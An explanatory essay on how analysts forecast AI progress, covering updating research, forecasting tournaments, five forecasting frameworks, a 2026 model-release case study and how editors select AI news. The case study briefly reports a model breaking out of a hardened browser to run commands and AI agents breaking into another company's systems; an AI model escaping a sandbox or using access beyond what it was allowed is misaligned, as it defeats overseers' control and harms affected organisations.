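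Outside the laboratory, nobody knows exactly how much a forecast should change in response to news. Augenblick and colleagues therefore use a test that doesn't require knowing the correct revision. They measure the uncertainty of a forecast *p* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50%, and its movement as the sum of its squared changes. If a forecaster follows Bayes' rule, average movement must equal the average fall in uncertainty. A forecast that goes from 20% to 40%, back to 20%, up to 40% and back to 20% again has a movement of 4 × 0.2², or 0.16, but its uncertainty has not fallen at all. One such series may be bad luck, but if movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty on average over many questions, the forecaster is overreacting. Analysts can run this test on their own published forecasts before the questions resolve, without knowing how informative any news item was.

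The researchers applied it to more than five million transactions in a sports betting market and more than four million daily prices of stock-index options. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and a day's news usually reveals little, and they moved too little shortly before the outcome. In the options data, the reversal came about two weeks before expiry. This part of the study is observational and uses time to the outcome as a stand-in for signal strength. Option prices also depend on how traders feel about risk. Still, the results suggest that having experience and money at stake does not remove the errors.

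### Forecasters who revise often

Forecasting tournaments use real questions but are less controlled than laboratory experiments. From 2011 to 2015 the Good Judgment Project, a research team, competed in a tournament on world politics sponsored by IARPA, a US agency that funds intelligence research. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) analysed 515 of the project's volunteer forecasters, who worked alone and could revise their estimates at any time. The 481 questions in the data typically stayed open for about three months.

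The researchers split each person's questions into two random halves. They measured how that person updated forecasts on one half and used this to predict accuracy on the other. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome. The score runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.5.

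An untrained forecaster with average habits would score 0.36. Making 2.8 forecasts per question instead of the usual 1.7 would change that score to 0.33, as would making revisions that averaged 10 points instead of 20. People who often re-entered their previous number did slightly worse than average. Superforecasters, the top 2% of each season, made 5.1 forecasts per question after earning the title and moved 11 points at a time, although by then they worked in teams.

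Forecasters who made small revisions were more accurate from their first forecast, so they had less to correct. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that shrinking revisions would help analysts. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the scores as if everyone had moved more or less than they did, and found that revisions 20% to 30% larger would have improved accuracy by 0.3% on average. If anything, these forecasters underreacted very slightly. The case for frequent revision is stronger, because frequent updaters began no better than anyone else and improved as the question went on. But it too rests on a correlation, and people who update often may care more or read more.

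As an experiment within the project, the organisers randomly assigned about half the participants to an hour of training in base rates, combining sources and updating. The training improved accuracy by 8% to 10%. The researchers report in Scientific American that the trained group also made smaller and more frequent revisions. Because assignment was random, the training caused both the gain in accuracy and the change in how people revised. Atanasov and colleagues conclude from a statistical analysis that the smaller revisions accounted for some of the gain in accuracy. This conclusion is less certain than the effect of the training, because forecasters were not randomly assigned to revise in smaller steps.

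Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier compared experts by their style of thinking. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 specialists who gave probabilities for political and economic events over many years. He used a questionnaire to place them on a scale between two types made famous by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin: hedgehogs, who explain most things through one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust all of them somewhat. Foxes were more accurate. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own field, where they knew more that they could use to defend their big idea.

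This finding is also a correlation. Tetlock could not assign experts to a style, so a person who becomes a fox on purpose may not become as accurate as one. The average also doesn't show that any particular big idea is wrong. A forecaster who has explained AI progress by computing power alone may have forecast well for a decade, and an average over hundreds of political experts can't show whether that forecaster will do as well in the next decade.

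### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have tried to correct such habits with a procedure called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency, developed it to stop analysts from settling on a favourite explanation and collecting support for it. The analyst lists all the plausible hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. Evidence that fits every hypothesis does not help the analyst choose between them. The analyst then tries to reject hypotheses and keeps the one with the least evidence against it.

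Much of this agrees with Bayes' rule, but the label "consistent" doesn't show how much more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than another. Most people would mark the invented benchmark record as consistent with both fast and slow progress and set it aside. Ten independent records of this kind would multiply the odds of fast progress by 58, but they would make no difference in a basic ACH table.

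Trials have given limited support to analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) tested it on professionals, half of whom had experience in intelligence analysis. ACH reduced bias towards a favoured explanation only among those without that experience. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts either to use ACH or to work as they pleased on a problem with a known correct answer. The evidence on bias was mixed, and ACH may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

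Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found that analysts trained in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) were slightly less accurate than untrained colleagues, although they were better at judging which information was useful. The researchers cut the error by more than half by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts.

Defenders of ACH can reply that the trained analysts in the 2019 trial skipped some of its steps, so the trial tested the training as much as the method, and that the problem supplied the hypotheses, although ACH is largely meant to make analysts think of more. Both replies are reasonable, but neither is evidence that the method works. Analysts of AI developments have better grounds for using the table to list rival explanations than for using it to choose between them.

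### What the participants already knew

Laboratory participants know which hypotheses are possible and how informative each signal is, whereas AI analysts know neither. Without that information, an experimenter could not determine the right answer.

In the coin example, which series is better evidence depends on the list of hypotheses. Thirty-two heads in 60 flips are better evidence for a 70% heads bias than four heads in five, but only because the coin must have one of two biases. If the coin could also be fair, and all three possibilities have the same prior, four heads in five make the heads bias 66% probable, while 32 in 60 make it 3% probable, because a fair coin is about 34 times as likely as a heads-biased one to produce the longer series. A participant who preferred the shorter series would be wrong under the experiment's rules, but would be right if the coin could also have been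 fair.

The experiments therefore don't directly measure how far AI analysts overreact or underreact. But they give a reason to expect analysts to pay too little attention to the quality of a source, since participants neglected it even when the exact figures were on the screen. Massey and Wu recommend working harder to find out how reliable signals are and how often conditions change. They also note that their studies don't show how people estimate these things for themselves.

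Tournament forecasters had to do that, which makes their results more relevant to AI. But other people wrote their questions and listed the possible answers, and most questions closed within months. Someone forecasting AI must first decide which questions are worth asking, and may then wait ten years for an outcome.

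## The main frameworks and what each one makes visible

Forecasters who must choose their own questions usually start with a framework. Five frameworks recur in published work, focusing respectively on computing power, the length of tasks AI systems complete, the automation of AI research, the spread of AI through the economy, and the limits of current methods.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the field for RAND. By artificial general intelligence (AGI), the researchers mainly mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the text, while the researchers supplied outlines, checked the references and corrected errors, including citations of papers that did not exist. They do not claim to offer new evidence or a systematic review, so the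 text is most useful as a guide to who disagrees with whom, and about what.

### Archetypes and cruxes

Sarma and colleagues sort forecasters into three archetypes. Scaling maximalists expect more computing power and AI-assisted research to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Paradigm shift advocates think deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, needs new ideas first. The more optimistic among them expect AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and the more sceptical expect it in the 2050s or later. Economic sceptics may accept any of these dates but expect the economy to change much more slowly than the technology.

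An economic sceptic and a scaling maximalist can seem to disagree when they don't. For example, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

The review looks for the real disagreements by identifying cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change at least one side's view. The capability crux is whether existing methods will reach AGI with more computing power and data. The takeoff crux is how quickly AI will improve once it matches people at key intellectual tasks. The diffusion crux is how quickly AGI would transform the economy and society.

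### Computing power and scaling

The scaling framework rests on a statistical regularity. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and researchers have found that loss falls as a power law of the computing power used in training:

loss = *k* × (computing power)^(−*a*)

Suppose *a* is 0.05 (an invented value). Doubling the computing power then cuts the loss by 3.4%, and multiplying it by ten thousand cuts the loss by 37%. Each further cut of the same percentage requires multiplying the computing power by the same factor again, which is why people who hold this view closely follow training budgets, chip supplies and data centres.

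The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, cites an estimate that by 2030 developers could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4. The increase from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to GPT-4 was about as large. This growth probably can't continue much longer, because a trillion-dollar computing cluster may be close to what the US economy can sustain. Many forecasters therefore expect AGI either before 2030 or much later.

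Followers of this framework regard new model designs as incidental and pay little attention to reports that a model has suddenly acquired an ability. Some apparent jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a problem has ten steps and a model's success rate on each rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of solving the whole problem rises from 11% to 60%. Researchers who give partial credit see a smooth improvement.

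Sarma and colleagues say the best test of the framework will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. The largest runs in early 2026 cost between $100 million and $1 billion. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so higher scores alone would do little to settle the disagreement. If much larger models still failed at unfamiliar tasks, causal reasoning and long, multi-step problems, that would count against the framework. A shortage of data could also break the trend. By one estimate, developers will use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032, and nobody knows whether machine-generated text can fully replace it.

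The best argument for the framework is that the regularity has held over several orders of magnitude. It also gives early notice, because analysts can learn something about future models from a data centre under construction, whereas a benchmark can only test models that already exist. Its weakness is in inferring useful ability from lower loss. Some forecasters have tried to connect the two by estimating how much computing power would match a human brain, but their estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

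### Length of completed tasks

Analysts who follow time horizons make a more modest causal claim, that AI systems fall short in real jobs largely because they can't finish long pieces of work. If so, the length of task a system can complete indicates how much work it could take over, whether developers achieved that length with larger models, better training or better memory. A forecast based on time horizons can therefore remain valid after a change of method that would invalidate a forecast based on computing power.

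The projection assumes compound growth. METR found that the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and about every four months in 2024 and 2025. In December 2025 it estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A working month of about 167 hours is 33 times as long, or roughly five doublings. The horizon would reach a working month in late 2028 if it doubled every seven months, or in the summer of 2027 if it doubled every four.

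These analysts give little weight to exam scores, the number of people who use a chatbot, or a new model that falls on the trend line. They care much more about a change in the horizon's doubling time. The framework would be in doubt if the horizon stopped growing for a year or two, or if it kept growing while AI systems still could not complete comparable work outside the tests.

As Hastings-Woodhouse explains, the METR study covered software tasks, where results are easy to check. Most jobs consist of overlapping tasks that depend on context. A language model writes good emails, but it can't follow up on a conversation that nobody has told it about. This is a strong objection to the idea that a system with a one-month time horizon could do a month of anybody's job. The objection is weaker for AI research, because much of that work is writing and testing software.

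### AI research automation

Under the feedback framework, automating AI research would speed up further automation. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that had trained an artificial researcher could run many copies. Hastings-Woodhouse cites one researcher's estimate that a company could run millions of copies by 2027 and make years of progress in days.

People who disagree on the takeoff crux differ mainly in how strong they expect this feedback to be. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, expects a gradual takeoff, in which the economy doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. Even the four-year doubling would mean growth of 19% a year. Others expect AI companies to make years of progress in weeks or months, before people outside notice. Sarma and colleagues describe a third position, that shortages of hardware, data or ideas could hold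 back progress for a decade or more after AI systems take over the research.

The share of research that AI performs can be a misleading guide to how much faster research goes, because the remaining tasks determine the speed. Suppose a project takes 100 days. If AI does 80 days' worth of the work instantly, the project takes 20 days and goes five times as fast. If AI does 95 days' worth, it goes 20 times as fast. But if the remaining tasks include waiting for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips, adding more artificial researchers won't shorten the wait. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a study which found that the biggest past advances in algorithms depended on large increases in computing power.

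In 2023, Tom Davidson modeled the full feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In his model, it takes only a few years under a wide range of assumptions to get from AI that slightly speeds up research to AI that can replace the researchers. The estimate depends mostly on how fast AI can take over research tasks, which nobody knows. No independent group has systematically tried to reproduce the model.

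People with this view give little weight to downloads, sales and national productivity figures, because the acceleration could happen inside a company before any of them change. The view would lose support if AI did a growing share of the research for several years and new models still improved no faster than before. Sarma and colleagues note that more automation may be needed just to keep up the current pace.

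Outsiders can hardly check this, since AI companies hold the best data and have an interest in emphasising how much their systems contribute. An analyst may then treat a lack of visible acceleration as a sign of secrecy, so that no evidence could count against the claim. To guard against this, analysts can say in advance what outsiders should see if the acceleration is real, such as faster gains in released models within a year.

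Still, there are good reasons to take the framework seriously. AI systems do best at programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and AI research needs these skills. In METR's 2024 tests, AI agents outperformed human experts at AI research tasks with a two-hour limit, although the humans gained more from extra time. If the rapid version is correct, an analyst who waits for economic statistics will find out too late.

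### Diffusion through the economy

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, and they accept that it may transform society. They use the phrase to describe current AI, to predict the foreseeable future and to advise on how to treat the technology.

They argue that the effects of a technology depend on slow processes that begin after its invention. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates their three stages with an example from law. Creating a new language model is invention, using it to build a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion. On this view, most advances in generative AI so far have been inventions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of the same argument, Narayanan adds that testing a model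 does not show whether products based on it are useful.

The standard precedent is the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Economists explain such delays with the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology must also retrain staff and reorganise work, and most of this investment doesn't count as output. Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units, and the firm moves ten of them to redesigning its processes. Measured productivity falls by 10%. If the redesign works and the same 100 people later produce 120 units, productivity is 20% higher than at the start.

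An analyst using this framework watches how deeply firms have built AI into their work, along with productivity statistics, liability rules and professional regulation. Record benchmark scores and changes in which company has the best model are minor news. Even ChatGPT's 100 million users within two months of launch count for little, because signing up is much easier than reorganising a firm.

Large gains across the economy soon after a new capability appeared would be evidence against slow diffusion. So would AI systems that removed obstacles to their own adoption, for instance by learning a firm's procedures on the job. Small effects are harder to interpret. A study of the Danish labour market found minimal effects up to early 2024, which is consistent both with AI never mattering much and with being in the early part of a J-curve. Sarma and colleagues doubt that evidence can settle the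 disagreement about diffusion step by step. Economic sceptics could make their forecast easier to test by naming a date by which they expect the upturn.

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the word "normal" because Narayanan himself has described a future in which chief executives leave most big decisions to AI. This is a fair complaint about the label, but it doesn't refute the forecast, because one can expect extremely capable AI and still expect firms, courts and regulators to take decades to adapt to it.

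The strongest support for the framework is historical. Sarma and colleagues cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that in past technological revolutions the balance of power shifted towards the countries that spread a technology widely, whether or not they had pioneered it. If he is right, a government analyst who watches only the leading laboratories will miss how widely countries are adopting AI, which matters more to the balance of power.

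### Limits of current methods

Critics of the current paradigm agree that test scores will keep rising, but they don't think this will lead to AGI. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, argues that systems that generate text by predicting one word fragment after another cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of how the world works, sensory contact with it and the ability to plan. He proposes a design that learns abstract representations by observing the world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts deep learning more broadly. Other critics want to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules.

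They don't always expect human-level AI to arrive late. LeCun said in 2024 that it would take "several years if not a decade", with a chance of much longer. They disagree with the scaling camp as much about how to reach it as about when. In a stronger version of the argument, current systems also can't invent the methods that would replace them, so automating AI research would not remove the limit.

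These critics look for failures on problems unlike anything in the training data, and for progress with rival designs. They have little interest in bigger budgets or higher scores on familiar tests. They also take everyday physical skills seriously. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that expert-level board games are easier for computers than the perception and movement of a one-year-old. By that reasoning, a system that solves hard mathematics but can't load a dishwasher may have mastered only the easier part of intelligence.

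They have good reason to distrust such scores. In one study that Sarma and colleagues cite, researchers hid one answer option in questions from a widely used exam benchmark, and GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57% of the time. The questions may have been in its training data.

If scaled-up versions of current systems reliably solved unfamiliar problems with many steps, that would be evidence against the framework. But the two camps have not agreed on what "current" means. Scaling maximalists already allow for external tools, document search and step-by-step reasoning, while the more optimistic critics think only targeted innovations are needed. Either side could cite a system with a new form of memory as support, so critics need to say beforehand which additions would amount to a new paradigm.

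### How robust the signals are

Sarma and colleagues rate six signals by how consistent and independent they are, which is different from how well they predict a date.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | Necessary for new capabilities, but not sufficient |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving to earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and participants are not representative |
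| Continued scaling laws | Medium | May break if methods or tests change |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record, and very sensitive to assumptions |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | No agreement on how AI will spread |

Some of the high ratings look generous. The companies that invest most in AI also tend to predict AGI soonest, so their spending and predictions are not independent evidence, as the review acknowledges. Surveys, prediction markets and computer models have all moved towards earlier dates, but the people behind them read the same news and often know one another.

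A robust signal may also do little to resolve a particular crux. Scaling maximalists and their critics both expect computing power to keep growing, so further growth is little evidence for one view over the other (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), however accurately analysts measure it.

The six signals are mostly inputs and collective judgements. The review lists demonstrated abilities, such as task length and research automation, in a separate table and does not rate them, so they cannot be compared with computing power by rating. The lack of a rating is not evidence that they are less informative.

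### GPT-6 Astra through five frameworks

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how much the five readings can differ. The most widely quoted result came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals players must work out for themselves. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores, which differ because of the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees and remembers.

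The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. Astra scored 62.7% with it, at a cost of about $26,000. The other harness uses OpenAI's context-management features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Astra scored 99.9% with these features, at a cost of about $19,000.

Many reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. On the standard harness, the increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

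OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under the company's safety rules. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. Experts who tested Astra found that it could break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the computer.

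According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got the model on the first day and paying ChatGPT users got it over the following days, and the public version refuses requests such as writing a demonstration attack. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that its safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

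| Framework | Facts that its users put first | Facts that they pass over |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The rise from 7.8% to 62.7%, and how much training produced it | Rules on access |
| Task length | How long Astra can work unaided | The near-perfect score on short games |
| Research automation | New mathematical results, self-made tools and paused training runs | Prices and subscription plans |
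| Diffusion | Restricted access, interruptions and cost | Both ARC-AGI-3 scores |
| Limits of current methods | Success at unfamiliar games on the standard harness | The rollout |

A scaling analyst can't tell whether the increase was on trend, because OpenAI credits pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment research without saying how much each contributed. The second harness added 37 points with no further training, which is hard to reconcile with the view that harness improvements are incidental. In defence of the scaling view, the ability must already have been in the model, since Astra scored 96.7% on that harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

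An analyst of time horizons learns little from the near-perfect score. ARC Prize's human testers attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, and doing well at games that take about ten minutes doesn't show that a system can finish a week's work. The safeguards matter more to this analyst because they may stop long-running agents, in which case customers could get less out of Astra than its test results suggest.

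Astra also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 186, improving on the previous bound of 240. This is original research, but in mathematics rather than AI. Its work on the ARC-AGI-3 games was closer to the feedback loop, because it wrote its own software tools when testers gave it a place to run code. After OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back one large run until 28 August. A model of the loop that includes only chips, data and ideas would not have accounted for this delay.

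Followers of Narayanan and Kapoor would point to ordinary obstacles. Business customers have no access until an administrator turns it on, and Astra costs two and a half times as much as Sol per unit of text. The two models scored the same on the general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, although the firm replaced that version with a harder one the next day. Even the gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 scores fits this framework, which treats a harness as part of innovation, the work of turning a model into a usable product.

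The diffusion framework is least helpful on the cyber designation, because a serious attack needs only one person or one badly controlled agent with access, and no industry has to reorganise first. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to introduce security measures before wide deployment, based on demonstrated capabilities. They also accept Narayanan and Kapoor's point that practical barriers help determine whether a new capability gives attackers an advantage.

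The release counted most heavily against critics of current methods. Astra turned unfamiliar games into what ARC Prize calls "compact symbolic world models", and with OpenAI's context management it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more actions than people even in games the systems could solve. These results justify a large change to any forecast that scaled-up language models could not do this.

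But the games follow fixed rules towards fixed goals, and they don't test LeCun's point about the senses. ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". A critic might also argue that explicit symbolic notes are what the symbolic camp had asked for all along. That argument would be more convincing from someone who had made it before the release.

Of the three cruxes, the release bears most on capability and hardly at all on diffusion. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that the best models were well below expert level on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had limited ability to carry out complex security-related operations on their own. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath tier, and the Critical designation contradicts the second description. ARC Prize's results are better supported than the designation, because ARC Prize ran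 its own tests and published every result, whereas OpenAI selected the evidence for the designation. TNW also reports that OpenAI changed five of its published scores after the launch.

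## How editors, newsletters, expert scans and software select

Analysts can use a framework to decide what kind of news to look for, but most start from a selection already made by editors, newsletter writers, expert committees or, more recently, language models. Several of the people responsible for these selections have explained how they cut a long list to a short one, but they have said much less about who checks what they left out.

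### A newsroom's list

On 21 April 2026 two executive editors of *MIT Technology Review*, Amy Nordrum and Niall Firth, presented the magazine's first list of "10 Things That Matter in AI Right Now". TechTarget's *Q&A* (2026) gives all ten:

- data for training humanoid robots
- "LLMs+", the editors' name for whatever follows today's large language models (LLMs)
- AI-assisted scams
- world models, which learn how an environment behaves
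- military uses of AI
- deepfakes
- teams of cooperating AI agents
- China's open-source models
- artificial scientists
- public resistance to AI

Nordrum told the interviewer that MIT Technology Review's AI reporters and editors began by brainstorming about the main trends, the latest advances and the ways the technology was changing. According to the magazine's announcement, the newsroom then debated the ideas and chose ten. The announcement doesn't mention a scoring system.

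Nordrum has described in more detail how the magazine selects its older list, which covers ten breakthrough technologies of every kind. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *Technology Trends to Watch in 2023* (2023), she said that almost 30 staff members had discussed more than 50 nominations. They looked for technologies at an important moment, such as a discovery that had just made the technology possible, a first real-world test, or readiness for wide commercial use. They also preferred technologies that would affect many people to those that would help only a specialised field.

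AI had become hard to fit into that list, which has ten places for all of technology. The 2026 edition already included AI data centres and AI companions. Nordrum said in MIT Technology Review's announcement (2026) that the list also highlighted advances in biotechnology, space and climate that the editors didn't want people to miss. A separate list had ten places for AI alone.

It also let the editors choose different kinds of things. In *Other People's Breakthrough Technologies* (2013), MIT Technology Review said that its general list covered specific technologies, not overall trends such as the mobile internet. That rule would exclude public resistance or a strategy that many Chinese companies share. In *Exclusive First Look* (2026), the magazine promised that its AI list would include technologies, trends, ideas and movements.

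The broader scope suits a reader who wants an overview, but it makes the list harder to use in a forecast. None of the ten topics has a date or a probability, so it will be hard to judge in 2028 whether the editors were right about "resistance".

How the staff divide a subject affects how many places it gets on the list. Three of them had different ideas about what would follow large language models, but they merged these into one item after noticing that most were additions to such models. Scams and deepfakes kept separate places, although Nordrum admitted to TechTarget that one is more or less a subset of the other. Firth defended separating them by purpose, since many deepfakes are made to harass women or for political ends, while most scams are about money. The magazine's China reporter, Caiwei Chen, supplied the background for the item on Chinese models. A newsroom without a China reporter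 might have treated the stir in early 2025 over a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek as an isolated event.

The general list has a mixed record. Nordrum counts cloud computing, which the magazine picked in 2010 and 2011, as a success. She counts Baxter, a factory robot from the 2013 list, as a failure, because few companies bought it and its maker closed five years later. MIT Technology Review's *The thinking behind the 10 breakthrough technologies* says the magazine wrongly predicted that social media and broadcast television would merge, but that the editors were more often too early than wrong.

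Nordrum has said that she nominated a new generation of space stations for the 2023 list, but her colleagues turned it down because the plans were preliminary and nobody knew what research the stations would make possible. Commercial space stations appeared on the 2026 list. By then, she told the radio station WYSO (2026), the company Vast was hoping to launch the first one as early as May. Waiting seems reasonable, given that the magazine tends to pick things too early.

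MIT DUSP's *Flipping Flops*, a notice from the university's urban planning department, describes a course in which Fábio Duarte and James Scott examined why some of the breakthroughs the magazine had picked failed. According to eWeek's *MIT’s Top 10 Breakthrough Tech for 2025* (2025), Firth talked a conference audience through the near-misses for that year's list. But near-misses include only technologies that somebody nominated. Finding out how many important technologies the newsroom never considered would require a separate list of what turned out to matter, compiled by people who had not seen the magazine's list.

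If a magazine reviews only the predictions it made, it will not find important developments that it failed to predict. The magazine's review of its AI predictions for 2025 illustrates this limit. *I 5 trend da seguire sull'IA secondo il Mit* (2026), an article by the Italian news agency AGI, reports that the magazine claimed success on world models, reasoning models, AI for science and closer ties between AI companies and national security. The magazine had also predicted competition for the chipmaker Nvidia, and this arrived late in the year. All five predictions look good, but the successes AGI lists do not include Chinese open models, even though the magazine considered 2025 a turning point for them.

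### A newsletter writer's synthesis

Jack Clark, a former journalist who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, selects research for his newsletter, *Import AI*. He usually summarises a few papers in each issue and adds a paragraph on why each one matters. He may think a paper matters for reasons well outside its subject.

In issue 454, for example, Clark covered a paper in which Huawei researchers tested a compact way of storing numbers while training a model. Their format raised the model's error by about 1.0% compared with full precision, while a Western-developed format raised it by about 1.5%. Few readers outside chip design would care about that half-point difference, but Clark chose the paper because he saw it as a sign that Chinese hardware was maturing, and perhaps that US export controls were pushing Chinese companies to get more out of weaker chips.

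The Huawei paper is weak evidence that export controls influenced the company's compact format. Designers outside China had also developed one without facing such controls, so the paper would have been fairly likely either way. Clark said only that the controls may have had an influence.

In issue 455, from May 2026, he used the same kind of material to make a forecast. He put the probability that a leading AI model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement at about 60% by the end of 2028. His main evidence was a set of tests on which scores had risen quickly:

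| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench: fix real faults in software projects | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| METR's 50% time horizon | About 30 seconds (2022) | About 12 hours (2026) |
| CORE-Bench: reproduce a paper's results from its code | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench: compete in machine-learning contests | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
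| Anthropic's speed test: make a small model's training code run faster | 2.9 times as fast (May 2025) | 52 times as fast (April 2026) |

For comparison, a human researcher is expected to need four to eight hours to make the code in the speed test run four times as fast.

Other evidence was less clear-cut. On PostTrainBench, AI systems try to improve small language models with further training. The best systems scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions produced by human experts. Clark found no popular benchmark for designing kernels, the code that fits a calculation to a particular chip, so he listed individual papers. He also noted that AI agents already supervise other agents, and that companies were spending heavily on automating AI research.

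The experiment that came closest to research was Anthropic's, in which the task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Two researchers spent seven days on it and recovered 23% of the performance normally lost this way. A team of AI agents then recovered 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But when Anthropic applied the agents' best method to one of its commercial models with its usual training systems, the improvement was not statistically significant.

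Clark's inference runs as follows:

1. AI systems are software, and AI can now write almost any program and work for hours without help.
2. Much of an AI researcher's work consists of jobs that take a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments.
3. The field advances mainly when people enlarge a system that works, see what breaks and repair it. Ideas that change the whole field are rare.
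4. AI systems that can do this work could therefore improve their successors without having such ideas, though more slowly than if they had them.

Clark concedes that AI has not yet shown the creativity that the rare ideas require. Mathematicians who tried a Gemini model on about 700 open problems got 13 solutions and judged one of them mildly interesting. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played Move 37, a famously original move in the board game Go. Clark thinks AI has not produced a more impressive flash of insight since, and he counts that slightly against his forecast. He also accepts that mathematics and computer science may be unusually easy fields for AI to contribute to.

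This gap is why he gives only 30% for 2027. The two figures imply that if it hasn't happened by the end of 2027, it has a 30/70, or about 43%, chance of happening during 2028. If 2028 also passes without it, he says he will conclude that the current approach to AI has a fundamental deficiency. Few forecasters say in advance what result would make them give up their framework, and doing so makes the essay more useful than its headline probability alone. But he sometimes describes a system that trains its successor and sometimes one that "could plausibly" do so, and people may disagree about whether the weaker condition has been met.

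Clark knows that every benchmark has flaws and relies on the overall trend across them. This works when each test has different flaws, because they are unlikely to all skew the trend in the same direction, but it doesn't help with a flaw the tests share. Nearly all of them give the system a defined problem and a score to raise, whereas a researcher must also decide which problem is worth months of work. More tests of this type would not show whether AI can make that choice. In the Anthropic experiment, agents did best when a person gave each one a different research direction, because otherwise they tended to converge on a few ideas.

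The results also overlap, since better programming raises the score on most of the tests. All the tests in the table had already shown strong progress by the time Clark wrote. An analyst would want to know how many other tests of research skill had shown little progress, for the same reason that the best of ten company results is weaker evidence than a single result chosen beforehand.

Two of his items are Anthropic's own experiments, and the company stands to gain if people believe its models are close to automating research. He says he reasoned mainly from public information, so readers can check most of the figures without trusting him. Eight people gave him comments on the essay, and subscribers can reply. This feedback is a reasonable check on his errors, but readers can point out a missing study only if they know about it.

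The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026) summarised Clark's forecast for a wider audience. In June, Anthropic made a similar case in *When AI builds itself*, using public benchmarks and internal figures. For example, it said its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. An analyst who has already counted Clark's benchmarks should count only the internal figures as new, and outsiders can't easily check those.

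By October, Clark saw stronger signs of creativity. In a speech to a meeting of the International Monetary Fund, published in *Import AI 477* (2026), he said that AI had supplied core insights for proposed solutions to several long-standing mathematical problems. He concluded that the singularity, a period of progress too fast for people to keep up with, had begun. In the introduction, he says he both narrates events in AI and helps cause them.

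### A committee that could not wait a year

A large committee can draw on far more expertise than one writer, but it takes longer to publish. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses. More than 100 experts are involved, and over 30 countries and international organisations back the report, according to the Office of the Chair's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

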